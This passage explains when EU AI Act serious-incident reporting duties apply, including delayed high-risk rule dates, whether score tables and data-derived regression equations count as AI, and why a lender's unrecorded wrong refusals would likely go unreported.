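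The duty depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers backed postponing them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

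Rules written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act. A European version of the Australian tool might therefore not be covered if it consisted only of the table of scores, but its regression equations, which come from data, could bring it under the Act. A provider must report an incident only once it knows of it and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it, so a provider that doesn't monitor its system has less to report. The lender's 40 wrong refusals a day would not trigger a report under any of these laws unless someone showed that they were discriminatory, and the lender has no record that they were wrong.
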